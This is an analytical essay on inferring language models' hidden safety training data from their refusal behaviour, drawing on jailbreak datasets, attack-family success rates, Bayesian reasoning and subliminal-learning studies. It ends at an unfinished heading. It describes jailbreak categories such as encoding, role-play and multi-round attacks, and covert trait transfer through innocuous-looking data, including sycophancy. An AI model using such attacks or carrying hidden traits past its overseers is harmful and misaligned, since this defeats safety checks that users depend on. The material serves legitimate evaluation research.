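# Inferring a Language Model's Safety Training Data from Its Behavior

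## What outside evaluators can see and what they want to know

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude refuses some requests because its developer trained it to. The developer gathers example requests, pairs them with suitable answers (refusals for some, ordinary help for others) and adjusts the model until its own answers resemble them. These examples, along with any labels that mark one answer as better than another, make up the model's safety training data. Developers seldom publish this data. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would refuse if asked plainly. Models differ in which jailbreaks they resist, and an academic group, an auditor or a government institute may want to infer the training examples from that pattern. How much they can infer depends on how the examples shape the model and how much of the result outsiders can observe.

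### How a chat model is made

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developer starts with a network whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) are random, and trains it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens, depending on the size of the model. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse.

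Post-training then shapes the model's behavior, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with finished answers and adjusts the weights to make each answer more probable, token by token, given its prompt. A safety example at this step pairs a harmful request with a refusal, or a harmless request that sounds dangerous with a helpful answer. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and uses a frozen copy of the earlier model as a reference to limit drift. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can therefore teach refusal at this step with only prompts and a scoring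 rule, in which case the developer's data for this step contains no written refusals for an outsider to find.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, after each step. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, an automated judge marked 39.0% of the base model's answers as unsafe. For the instruction-following version, the figure was 3.0% after SFT, rose with DPO, and was 3.9% after RL. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the figures for the base, SFT and final models were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. SFT therefore produced nearly all the improvement, and the later steps reversed a little of it. But "SFT" covers two rounds here, because the developers started this version from a sibling model that had already gone through SFT for step-by-step reasoning, according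 to their report, *Olmo 3* (2025). An outsider who can query only the final model sees the combined effect of all these steps and cannot separate them.

Safety work also sometimes begins before post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, attributes alignment improvements to work ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in RL.

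### What safety training data looks like

Outside evaluators can see safety training data most clearly when the developer publishes its training recipe. For example, the Allen Institute for AI released its post-training recipe, Tülu 3, with datasets and code. The recipe's safety examples come from three public collections: WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with answers. Each prompt is either harmful or benign, and is written either plainly or in the style of a jailbreak. The benign prompts are included because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word or an elaborate framing.

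| Kind of prompt | Items | Author of the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Refusal by GPT-3.5 |
| Plain, benign | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Helpful reply by GPT-3.5 |
| Disguised, harmful | 82,728 | Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-4, rewriting the plain harmful prompts | The refusal from the plain version |
| Disguised, benign | 78,706 | The same rewriting method, on the plain benign prompts | Reply by GPT-3.5 |

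To disguise harmful requests, Jiang and colleagues drew on two public logs of real conversations with chatbots. They extracted 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics from 16,854 user prompts and grouped them into 5,688 distinct clusters. Language models then rewrote each plain harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Each disguised prompt is paired with the refusal to its plain version, so the model is trained to answer as though the disguise were absent.

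Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) originally made WildGuardMix, described in *WildGuard*, to train a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels prompts and answers as harmful or harmless and answers as refusals or not. Its training set has 86,759 items, more than half of them prompts without answers. About 87% of the items are synthetic. Another 1,888 are prompts from real users, and 9,491 come from older datasets by human annotators, including prompts from collections that Anthropic published. Text from one company's annotators can therefore reach another organization's model through two intermediate datasets.

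CoCoNot covers declining in a wider sense, including questions that nobody could answer as well as dangerous ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of the Olmo 3 post-training recipe, reports a total of 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot supplies only 10,957 of the SFT examples (roughly 0.5%) and 2,203 of the preference pairs (roughly 1.5%).

### What an outsider can observe

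An evaluator with black-box access can only send prompts and read the model's responses. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, but not the weights or the gradients, which are the directions in which training would move the weights.

Even the text may not come from the model under study. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two products share the same weights, but Fable 5 adds classifiers that watch for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. Testing Fable 5's refusals on hacking requests through the public service therefore measures the classifier and Opus 4.8's training. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra with the production safeguards off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. It also trained Astra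 to refuse more broadly for users it has flagged as high-risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of harmful requests could plausibly be flagged too, and would then get stricter refusals than most users do.

### Attack families and how to score them

An attack family is a group of jailbreak prompts that disguise harmful requests in the same general way. Researchers draw the lines differently. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, sort attacks into seven types:

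- logprob-based attacks follow token probabilities, gradients or similar signals toward a prompt that works;
- shuffle-based attacks scramble the surface of the text and leave its meaning readable;
- LLM-based attacks have a second language model write and refine the prompts;
- multi-round attacks lead up to the request over several turns of conversation;
- flaw-based attacks exploit a weak spot of a particular model, such as poor handling of some languages;
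- strategy-based attacks rely on persuasion or framing that people designed;
- template-based attacks mutate a stock of ready-made prompts.

Several of these types describe how an attacker finds a prompt rather than what the prompt looks like. An automated search by a second language model, for example, may produce a persuasive framing or a fictional one. Inferences about training data depend on the disguise, because that is what a training example would contain. Seven types are also coarse compared with the 5,688 clusters of Jiang and colleagues, so a model could be "trained on role-play" and still fail on most forms of it.

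Static attacks use fixed prompts or templates, while adaptive attacks revise the prompt based on the model's answers. Adaptive attacks are usually the harder test of a defense, but they make it difficult to compare models because each model gets different prompts. A static set gives every model the same prompts, but those prompts may have leaked into some models' training data.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker has. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *n* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 2% chance per try becomes 64% over fifty tries. In its adaptive tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attacks. Two models with the same average attack success rate may also fail on entirely different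 prompts, so some evaluators keep a vulnerability profile, the rate of non-refusal on each prompt of a fixed set.

A judge, which can be a person but is more often a model, decides what counts as a failure. Rao and colleagues point out that refusal and harmlessness are different, since a model can give a harmless answer to a harmless question without refusing. Their human annotators agreed more on whether an answer was a refusal (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on whether it was harmful (0.50). Automated judges vary more. At spotting refusals, a simple keyword matcher scored 71.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, while GPT-4 scored 98.1. Xu and colleagues evaluate a judge by the gap between the success rate it reports and the one humans report. This check works reasonably well for an average but poorly for a vulnerability profile,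 because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total but still make individual entries wrong.

A model's settings can also change its measured safety. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off and on. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% with reasoning off to 40.8% with it on. Both runs used the same weights, so a difference in training data can't explain the increase.

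### Five questions about the hidden data

"What was this model trained on?" bundles together questions that need different evidence. In rising order of ambition they are:

1. Did the developer train on this example? The answer concerns one prompt, or close variants of it.
2. Did the developer train on this dataset, for instance WildJailbreak?
3. Did the training data cover this attack family, from whatever source?
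4. How much safety data did the developer use, and of what kind? Kind includes the balance of plain and disguised prompts, and of harmful and benign ones.
5. Where did the data come from: human writers, another model, or public benchmarks?

Answering one of these questions helps less with the others than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50,000 of the 82,728 disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak for their own training runs, so their model trained on the dataset but not on about 40% of those prompts. Knowing that a model's training covered a family also doesn't identify the dataset. The disguised prompts in WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak come from the same rewriting tool, so a model that trained on either could show much the same strengths.

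Origin is the most complicated of the five, because the tactics, prompts and answers can each have a different author. *Olmo 3* replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones by GPT-4.1 in the SFT data for its instruction-following model. An outsider who recognized GPT-4.1's style in the resulting model would learn something about where the answers came from, but not who wrote the prompts.

Evaluators can use refusal rates most directly to infer which attack families the safety training data covers. Researchers can test whether a single example was in the data with statistical methods called membership inference, which usually require grey-box access.

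### What developers disclose

OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra show how much a large developer discloses about training in 2026. The system card has many pages of test results but only a very short account of the training: diverse datasets, a filter that reduces personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason and to follow the company's policies. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, adds a little. It puts the amount of text in the highest of three size ranges, "more than 10 trillion tokens". It lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, along with unnamed specialized models, both internal and third-party. Safety appears as one word in a list of things those specialized models may generate examples for. The training data also included conversations from ChatGPT and the coding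 product Codex, and material from vendors. From these documents, an outside evaluator can partly learn where the training data as a whole came from, but not how much of it taught the model to refuse, or against which attacks.

The account of robustness testing reveals more. OpenAI assembled its static jailbreak prompts using attacker models, including GPT-Red, an automated system that probes a model and revises its attacks. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had produced no training data, so the other half presumably came from the same source as some of the examples Astra trained on. Two months earlier, The Hacker News (2026) had quoted OpenAI as saying it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. A reader can conclude that OpenAI's safety data includes attacks by other models, but can't tell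 which disguises those attacks use.

Anthropic is no more forthcoming. Its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes their data as a "proprietary mix", covers post-training in one sentence, and mentions crowd workers who choose between answers and carry out safety evaluation and adversarial testing. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the release on the site deeplearning.ai, lists training data and methods as undisclosed. Jiang and colleagues observed in 2024 that every frontier developer kept its safety data closed, including those that released their weights. Xu and colleagues' table of ten models lists the alignment method of Qwen3-235B as "Not disclosed", although anyone can download the model's weights.

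Companies rarely explain why they withhold safety data, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Good safety data is expensive to make and easy for a competitor to copy. A list of the attacks in a training set would also help an attacker, who could concentrate on whatever is missing from it. And a company that trains on its users' conversations can't simply publish them. Anthropic comes closest to stating a motive when it explains why Fable 5 restricts work on building frontier models. The company worries about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems may lack comparable safeguards. That is a weak reason to withhold safety data in particular, since publishing it would help those developers build the safeguards.

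## When behavior can and cannot reveal training data

Developers disclose so little about their training data that an evaluator has to infer from a model's behavior what data may have caused it. Many training sets can produce the same behavior, so an observation supports one account of the data only to the extent that this account makes the observation more likely than rival accounts do.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

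Let *C* be the hypothesis that the safety training data covered a certain attack family, and let *E* be the observation that attacks from that family seldom succeed. Bayes' rule gives the probability of coverage once the evaluator has seen *E*:

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*E* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*E* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*E* | not *C*) P(not *C*)]

P(*C*) is the prior, the probability the evaluator gave to coverage before testing, and P(*C* | *E*) is the posterior. The same rule is easier to use with odds, where the odds of *C* are P(*C*) divided by P(not *C*):

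posterior odds = prior odds × P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the observation changes nothing, however impressive the model's resistance looks.

As an illustration, suppose the prior probability of coverage is 0.4, and a model would show low attack success with probability 0.9 if its data covered the family and 0.5 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, and the posterior is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.30), or about 0.55. After observing low attack success, the evaluator goes from thinking coverage somewhat unlikely to thinking it about as likely as not.

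Now the evaluator adds a control, checking that the model understands harmless requests in the same disguise and that it does worse on comparable disguises invented after its release. If only one uncovered model in ten would produce all these results, the probability for uncovered models drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the likelihood ratio rises to 9, and the posterior rises to about 0.86. This assumes that covered models still produce the results 90% of the time. If covered models often failed the control too, both probabilities would fall and the control would add much less evidence.

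Sending ten times as many prompts from the same family gives a more precise estimate of the attack success rate, but finding out why the rate is low still requires a control.

### Resistance without coverage

Safety training can generalize, so a model may resist attacks that its safety data never included. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) introduces a defense that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The defense rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when trained on those requests plus human-written and automatically optimized jailbreaks. An evaluator who saw a rejection rate of about 96% could hardly tell which of the two training sets was used. These figures may not apply to ordinary post-training, which changes a model differently.

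Some refusals come from pretraining. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of three base models on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% of them on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. The chat versions were therefore only about 1.9 times as likely to refuse, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model is a chat version. Two of the three base models date from after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining text may contain ChatGPT's refusals. But the third, LLaMA 1 7B, predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests. A commenter on the post reported that another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare prompt and 100% when the prompt described a polite assistant. How often a model refuses without safety training therefore depends heavily on the evaluator's prompt.

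Developers can also put safety examples into pretraining data on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), changes to pretraining alone cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 1.01% on one test. A chat model's resistance to attacks therefore doesn't show whether the relevant examples were added before or during post-training.

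A model may also fail to give harmful help because it doesn't understand the request. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model not yet tuned for safety in Hausa, a West African language, "refused" all 500 harmful Hausa prompts. A judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. Its perfect refusal score came largely from weak Hausa. Evaluators can catch this with little effort by also testing harmless requests in the same language or disguise. Without that test, they may mistake a failure to understand for the effect of safety training.

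### Failure as evidence of a gap

The practice of treating a successful jailbreak as a sign of a gap in the safety data goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). They observed that pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities, such as reading encoded text, that its safety examples may never cover. They used the term "mismatched generalization" for what happens when a harmful request relies on one of these abilities: the model understands and follows the request because its refusal training doesn't carry over.

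The evidence came from 30 attack methods, including a plain control, tested on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. An attack using encoded text got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 34% of 32 requests. It succeeded on only 3% with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 91% of that model's answers were unclear because it couldn't follow the encoding. Someone who judged safety data coverage by how rarely this attack succeeded would conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo had the better safety data.

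Inferring that a model's safety data lacked a type of disguised request because the model failed to refuse one requires three assumptions. The first is that the model can understand the disguised request, which researchers can check with a harmless request disguised the same way. The second is that safety training generalizes so narrowly that a model with relevant examples would have refused. The third is that nothing else in training explains the failure. Wei and colleagues had no access to the safety data and wrote only that it was "likely" to lack encoded requests. They acknowledged that closed models limited them to "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

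They proposed another cause, competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attack can make these aims conflict. The weakness may then remain even if the safety data contains the right examples, because the fault lies in what training rewards. Either cause can produce the same harmful answer, and the strongest attacks in the study exploited both.

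In the illustrative example, a high attack success rate has probability 0.1 with coverage and 0.5 without, so observing one lowers the probability of coverage from 0.4 to about 0.12. If 40% of covered models still had a high attack success rate, the same observation would lower it only to about 0.35. The inference therefore depends as much on how often models stay weak after training as on how often they resist attacks without it.

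Wei and colleagues found that models can still fail on subjects their safety training covered. They drew 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own adversarial testing, which had informed the models' safety training. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with none, but for each request, at least one disguise worked on each model. An evaluator would have been wrong to conclude from those failures that the developers had overlooked the topics, though the training data could still have lacked the disguises.

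Role-play attacks provide better evidence of what safety training covered. The most effective one succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4, while every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cited Anthropic documents as evidence that the company had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless control request that used the same framing. Training the model to distrust the framing could explain that refusal, whereas a general ability to recognize harm would not. The refusal therefore supports the inference more than another failed attack would.

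Researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies it to attacks that combine several disguises the model can resist individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it more cautiously, as a prominent hypothesis about failures whose causes are poorly understood.

### Coarse and fine claims

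A coarse claim such as "the developer used some role-play data" is true if any of many finer claims, such as "the developer used WildJailbreak", is true. The coarse claim is therefore at least as probable as any one of them.

In the worked example, the 0.4 prior for coverage could consist of 0.1 for WildJailbreak, 0.1 for WildGuardMix and 0.2 for private data, ignoring the possibility that the developer combined them. If each source would produce the observed resistance with probability 0.9, the controlled test raises coverage to 0.86 but WildJailbreak only to 0.21. Even if coverage were certain, WildJailbreak would reach only 0.25, because the test doesn't distinguish the three sources. The evaluator needs an observation that is more likely under one source than the others, such as a distinctive phrase from one dataset in the model's answers. Such a phrase could directly establish the fine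 claim, and therefore the coarse one.

Chance also affects the detailed pattern of failures, so the pattern may not offer such an observation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, with safety training held constant, vulnerability profiles correlated at 0.811 between models from repeated pretraining runs on the same data and at 0.779 between models pretrained on different data.

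There is also a theoretical limit on inferring specific training examples from behavior. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights. Each training step changes the weights according to the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Replacing every batch that contains a particular example with a matching batch that lacks it can therefore produce the same model.

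If training on two datasets produces identical weights, every answer is equally likely under both and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so neither queries nor inspection of the weights can tell the datasets apart. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a developer accused of training on an example could produce a forged training record that omits it. If the record passed verification, the accusation would fail. However, the matching batches come from a deliberate search by someone who knows the original training run, and two datasets assembled for ordinary reasons are unlikely to match so closely. The weights alone therefore cannot prove which dataset was used, but they may still support probable inferences.

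### Subliminal learning

Even the coarse inference that a model with some trait was trained on examples of it can be wrong. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no sign of it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure and repeated it with open-weight models:

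1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that makes it love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the teacher's system prompt.
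5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

In one run with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after it, even though the training set contained only numbers.

The original explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short version. Write the shared starting weights as θ₀ and the teacher's weights as θ₀ + ε*u*, where *u* is the direction in which the teacher moved (a vector of length 1) and ε is the distance. If training on the teacher's output moves the student by a small step δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

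‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · *u*)

For a small enough step, this is negative whenever δ points even partly along *u*. The student then moves toward the teacher as a whole, including the part of the teacher's change that produced the trait. Madl (2026) reports in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that Cloud and colleagues proved a related result. When the two models share a starting point, each step the student takes in learning from the teacher's output points at least partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. The proof doesn't determine how much of the trait the student acquires.

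Experiments with number sequences mostly support the condition, but there are exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between different small base models. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of pretraining data differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text, sharing a base model did not consistently increase transfer.

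Other conditions are less settled. Nief and colleagues found that the wolf preference fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen during training. The effect also vanished when they trained all the weights rather than a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights, and so did *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which implants the bias through the teacher's internal activations. Preference data can carry hidden effects more widely. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* shows that selected subsets of ordinary preference pairs can make models of several architectures take on a persona or reply in a language absent from the data.

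Most of these experiments concern favorite animals, and none shows resistance to an attack family passing from teacher to student. The closest case to refusal is Madl's test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false statements. The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect even though training ignored the words that marked agreement or correction. Developers train new models on the output of older ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, so a tendency to refuse could in principle pass between generations through examples that contain no refusals, most easily if the models share a base model.

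The hidden trait leaves a trace in the dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) proves that, under idealized sampling and without filtering, the system prompt that best explains the teacher's answers is the one that produced them. Searching for that prompt requires the training examples, which an evaluator with black-box access does not have.

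## Experiments that train models on known safety data

An evaluator can infer from a model's behavior that its safety training covered an attack family only if training on that family changes the model in a way that other training wouldn't. Researchers can look for such a change by training a model on examples they chose and then attacking it as an outsider would. Because they know what the model was trained on, they can see when an outsider's guess about the data would be wrong.

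### Fine-tuning on a public benchmark

Xu and colleagues suspected that newer models resist well-known jailbreak tests because of exposure, meaning that their training data contained the test prompts or close variants of them. To test this, they fine-tuned two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench, a public benchmark from which they took 200 harmful requests. They then compared the original and fine-tuned models under 13 attacks. Each attack disguised two sets of requests, the ones in HarmBench and a new set that the researchers had screened to overlap with HarmBench as little as possible in wording and meaning.

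Fine-tuning cut the mean attack success rate by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on the new requests, so nearly all of the benefit carried over to requests the models had not seen. The fine-tuned models still gave harmful answers to 32.1% of attacks on HarmBench, compared with 19.8% for two newer models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues concluded that exposure makes models more robust, but that the newer models' gains come mainly from better data, alignment and adversarial testing.

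The published results appear to contain a copying error. For all 13 attacks, the rates for fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench are identical to those for fine-tuned Qwen on the new requests. At least one of these two sets is probably wrong, and the averages above depend on both. The other two sets show a smaller drop. Qwen's mean on HarmBench fell from 56.4% to 36.0%, and Mistral's on the new requests fell from 55.2% to 37.1%. These figures come from different models, so they can't show how much more a model gains on requests it was trained on than on new ones.

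The next table uses only the two sets without the duplication and averages them by attack family.

| Attack family | Number of attacks | Qwen on HarmBench, before and after | Mistral on new requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template-based | 1 | 87.5% → 6.0% | 62.0% → 10.0% |
| Strategy-based | 4 | 62.5% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 40.5% |
| Shuffle-based | 2 | 34.5% → 16.0% | 35.0% → 5.0% |
| Logprob-based | 1 | 96.0% → 72.0% | 94.0% → 92.0% |
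| Multi-round | 1 | 78.5% → 60.0% | 82.0% → 70.0% |
| Flaw-based | 2 | 24.5% → 25.0% | 35.0% → 1.0% |
| LLM-based | 2 | 51.5% → 57.0% | 72.0% → 68.0% |

The template-based attack, GPTFuzzer, nearly stopped working on both models, while the multi-round attack lost much less of its effectiveness. The suspect figures for Mistral on HarmBench show the same contrast, with GPTFuzzer falling from 74.5% to 0 and the multi-round attack only from 76% to 58%. A plausible reason is that a template adds ready-made text around a request and often leaves the request itself recognizable, while a multi-round attack spreads the request over several messages, none of which resembles a HarmBench item.

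Three of the rates rose after fine-tuning, and two of the rises may be chance. The fine-tuned models' rates are all even numbers, which suggests that the researchers ran each attack on 50 requests. With 50 requests, a true rate of 50% can easily come out between 36% and 64%. Chance could therefore explain why the rate for an LLM-based attack on Qwen rose from 52% to 64%, and why the rate for a strategy-based attack on Mistral rose from 38% to 46%. But the rate for a flaw-based attack using encoded text rose from 14% to 38% on Qwen, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the rate for the same attack fell from 46% to 0% on Mistral. An evaluator who treated resistance to encoded text as a sign of exposure to the safety data would have been right about Mistral but wrong about Qwen.

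The strategy-based row is also uncertain. For one of its four attacks, another table in the paper lists the original Mistral's rate on the new requests as 54% instead of 2%. With that figure, the family's starting rate would be 62% and would drop by about 21 points instead of 8.5.

### Whether the result rules out leakage

Xu and colleagues' conclusion about newer models is plausible, but their experiment supports only part of it. If exposure to HarmBench also improves a model's results on new requests, a newer model's good results on new requests aren't evidence that it wasn't exposed. The argument therefore depends on the 12-point gap between the fine-tuned older models and the two newer ones.

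The researchers measured that gap using only one way of exposing a model to the data. Their account of the experiment omits the training recipe, including what answers the models learned to give and whether any training prompts were disguised. More passes over the data, or disguised versions of the requests, might have closed the gap. The newer models had also gone through their developers' full safety training, so the comparison can show that this exposure alone doesn't make a 7-billion-parameter model as robust as they are, but not how much exposure contributed to their robustness.

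The comparison also depends on which newer models are chosen. O1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the strongest of the newer models in the study. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B had attack success rates as high as 63%, about twice the fine-tuned models' average, so they show little improvement that leakage or anything else could explain.

Alibaba could have trained Qwen2.5 on HarmBench before Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it. They describe both of their fine-tuned models as older than HarmBench. Mistral-7B, from 2023, is older, but their own references place HarmBench at ICML in July 2024 and the Qwen2.5 technical report in December 2024. If Qwen2.5 had been trained on HarmBench, the "before" measurement came from an exposed model, and the experiment understates the effect of exposure on Qwen.

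Fine-tuning may also have made the models refuse more of everything. This effect can be severe. In one comparison, *AttentionSwitch* fine-tuned all the weights of four chat models on 120 examples, half harmful and half harmless. The models then rejected at least 97% of attacks, but they answered only 10% to 24% of ordinary harmless requests, while the original models had answered nearly all of them. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to about the level of guessing.

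The models fine-tuned on HarmBench can't have been refusing everything, since about a third of attacks still got harmful answers. But they may still have refused too often, which would explain why Xu and colleagues found lower attack success on both old and new requests. They don't describe testing the fine-tuned models on harmless requests, which could settle the question.

### Training on plain requests alone

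A model can resist disguised harmful requests even if its safety training data contained only plain ones, so an outsider who sees this resistance could wrongly infer that the data included disguised requests. Yong and Bach (2025) created such a case in *Self-Jailbreaking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training a chat model to reason about mathematics and science can undo its refusals. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Other researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 reasoning problems to make s1.1-7B, which gave harmful answers to 80.2% of them.

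Yong and Bach repeated that fine-tuning with 50 safety examples mixed in. Each example pairs a plain harmful request with written-out reasoning based on AI companies' usage policies. They did the same with one of Meta's Llama models. They then tested both models on plain requests, on three kinds of attack that the 50 examples did not contain, and on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts.

| Test | Qwen-based model, no safety examples | Llama-based model, no safety examples | Qwen-based model, 50 safety examples | Llama-based model, 50 safety examples |
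|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Rewording of the request | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

With the safety examples, success rates for three attack types fell by about 70 points or more. Examples of those attacks did not cause the drop, though an outsider comparing the models with and without the safety examples could easily infer that they did.

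"Unseen" here means absent from the 50 examples. The chat model that Yong and Bach started from already refused well, and Alibaba's safety data for it may have included disguised prompts. Training on so few examples probably revived this earlier training more than it taught the model something new. If so, the experiment shows how little data it takes to restore refusals, but it is weaker evidence that plain examples can teach a model to resist disguised prompts without earlier safety training.

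The WildJailbreak results may indicate missing coverage in the safety data. Attacks succeeded more often there than with the three attack types, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the Qwen-based model and 7 to 10 in the Llama one. WildJailbreak contains different requests from StrongREJECT, so the requests themselves could account for some of the difference. The stronger evidence is that training on the full set of 1,000 safety examples still left a success rate of 21.4% on WildJailbreak, compared with 24.6% for the Llama model trained on 50. Yong and Bach infer that safety data needs disguised prompts as well as plain ones. If an outsider finds that a model almost never answers plain harmful requests but still fails on a broad mixture of disguised ones, that is consistent with safety data made up mostly of plain requests, though a developer who included disguised prompts but trained on them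 ineffectively could produce the same pattern.

Training on one disguise can also protect against others. *Snare* (2026) describes a defense trained against attacks that add an optimized string to the end of a request. The defense lowered the average success rate from 38% to 4% for jailbreaks written by people, from 41% to 8% for an attack that relies on linguistic manipulation, and from 17% to 6% for prompts written by another language model. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, safety tuning on some categories of an attack made most of the other categories more effective. A model's chance of resisting an attack that its training didn't cover therefore varies greatly with the training method, which an outsider usually doesn't know.

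### Learning from a single example

An earlier study, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), measured how well defenses built from known attacks block related ones. The defenses started with as few as one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, covering different harmful requests, and the defenses learned from these. The researchers then tested each defense on new attacks that used the same strategies and on altered versions it had not seen.

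The best defense was a separate classifier that screened prompts before they reached the model. After training on one example of each attack strategy, it cut attack success more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on altered versions. It hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement. A defense that matched text patterns also worked well on the strategies in its training examples, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered versions than the classifier did. How well protection extends beyond the training examples therefore depends on the type of defense.

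The study also shows that it would be difficult to infer the amount or origin of a model's safety data from its resistance to attacks. A person may have supplied only one attack, with a language model generating the other thousand.

### The same examples with different training methods

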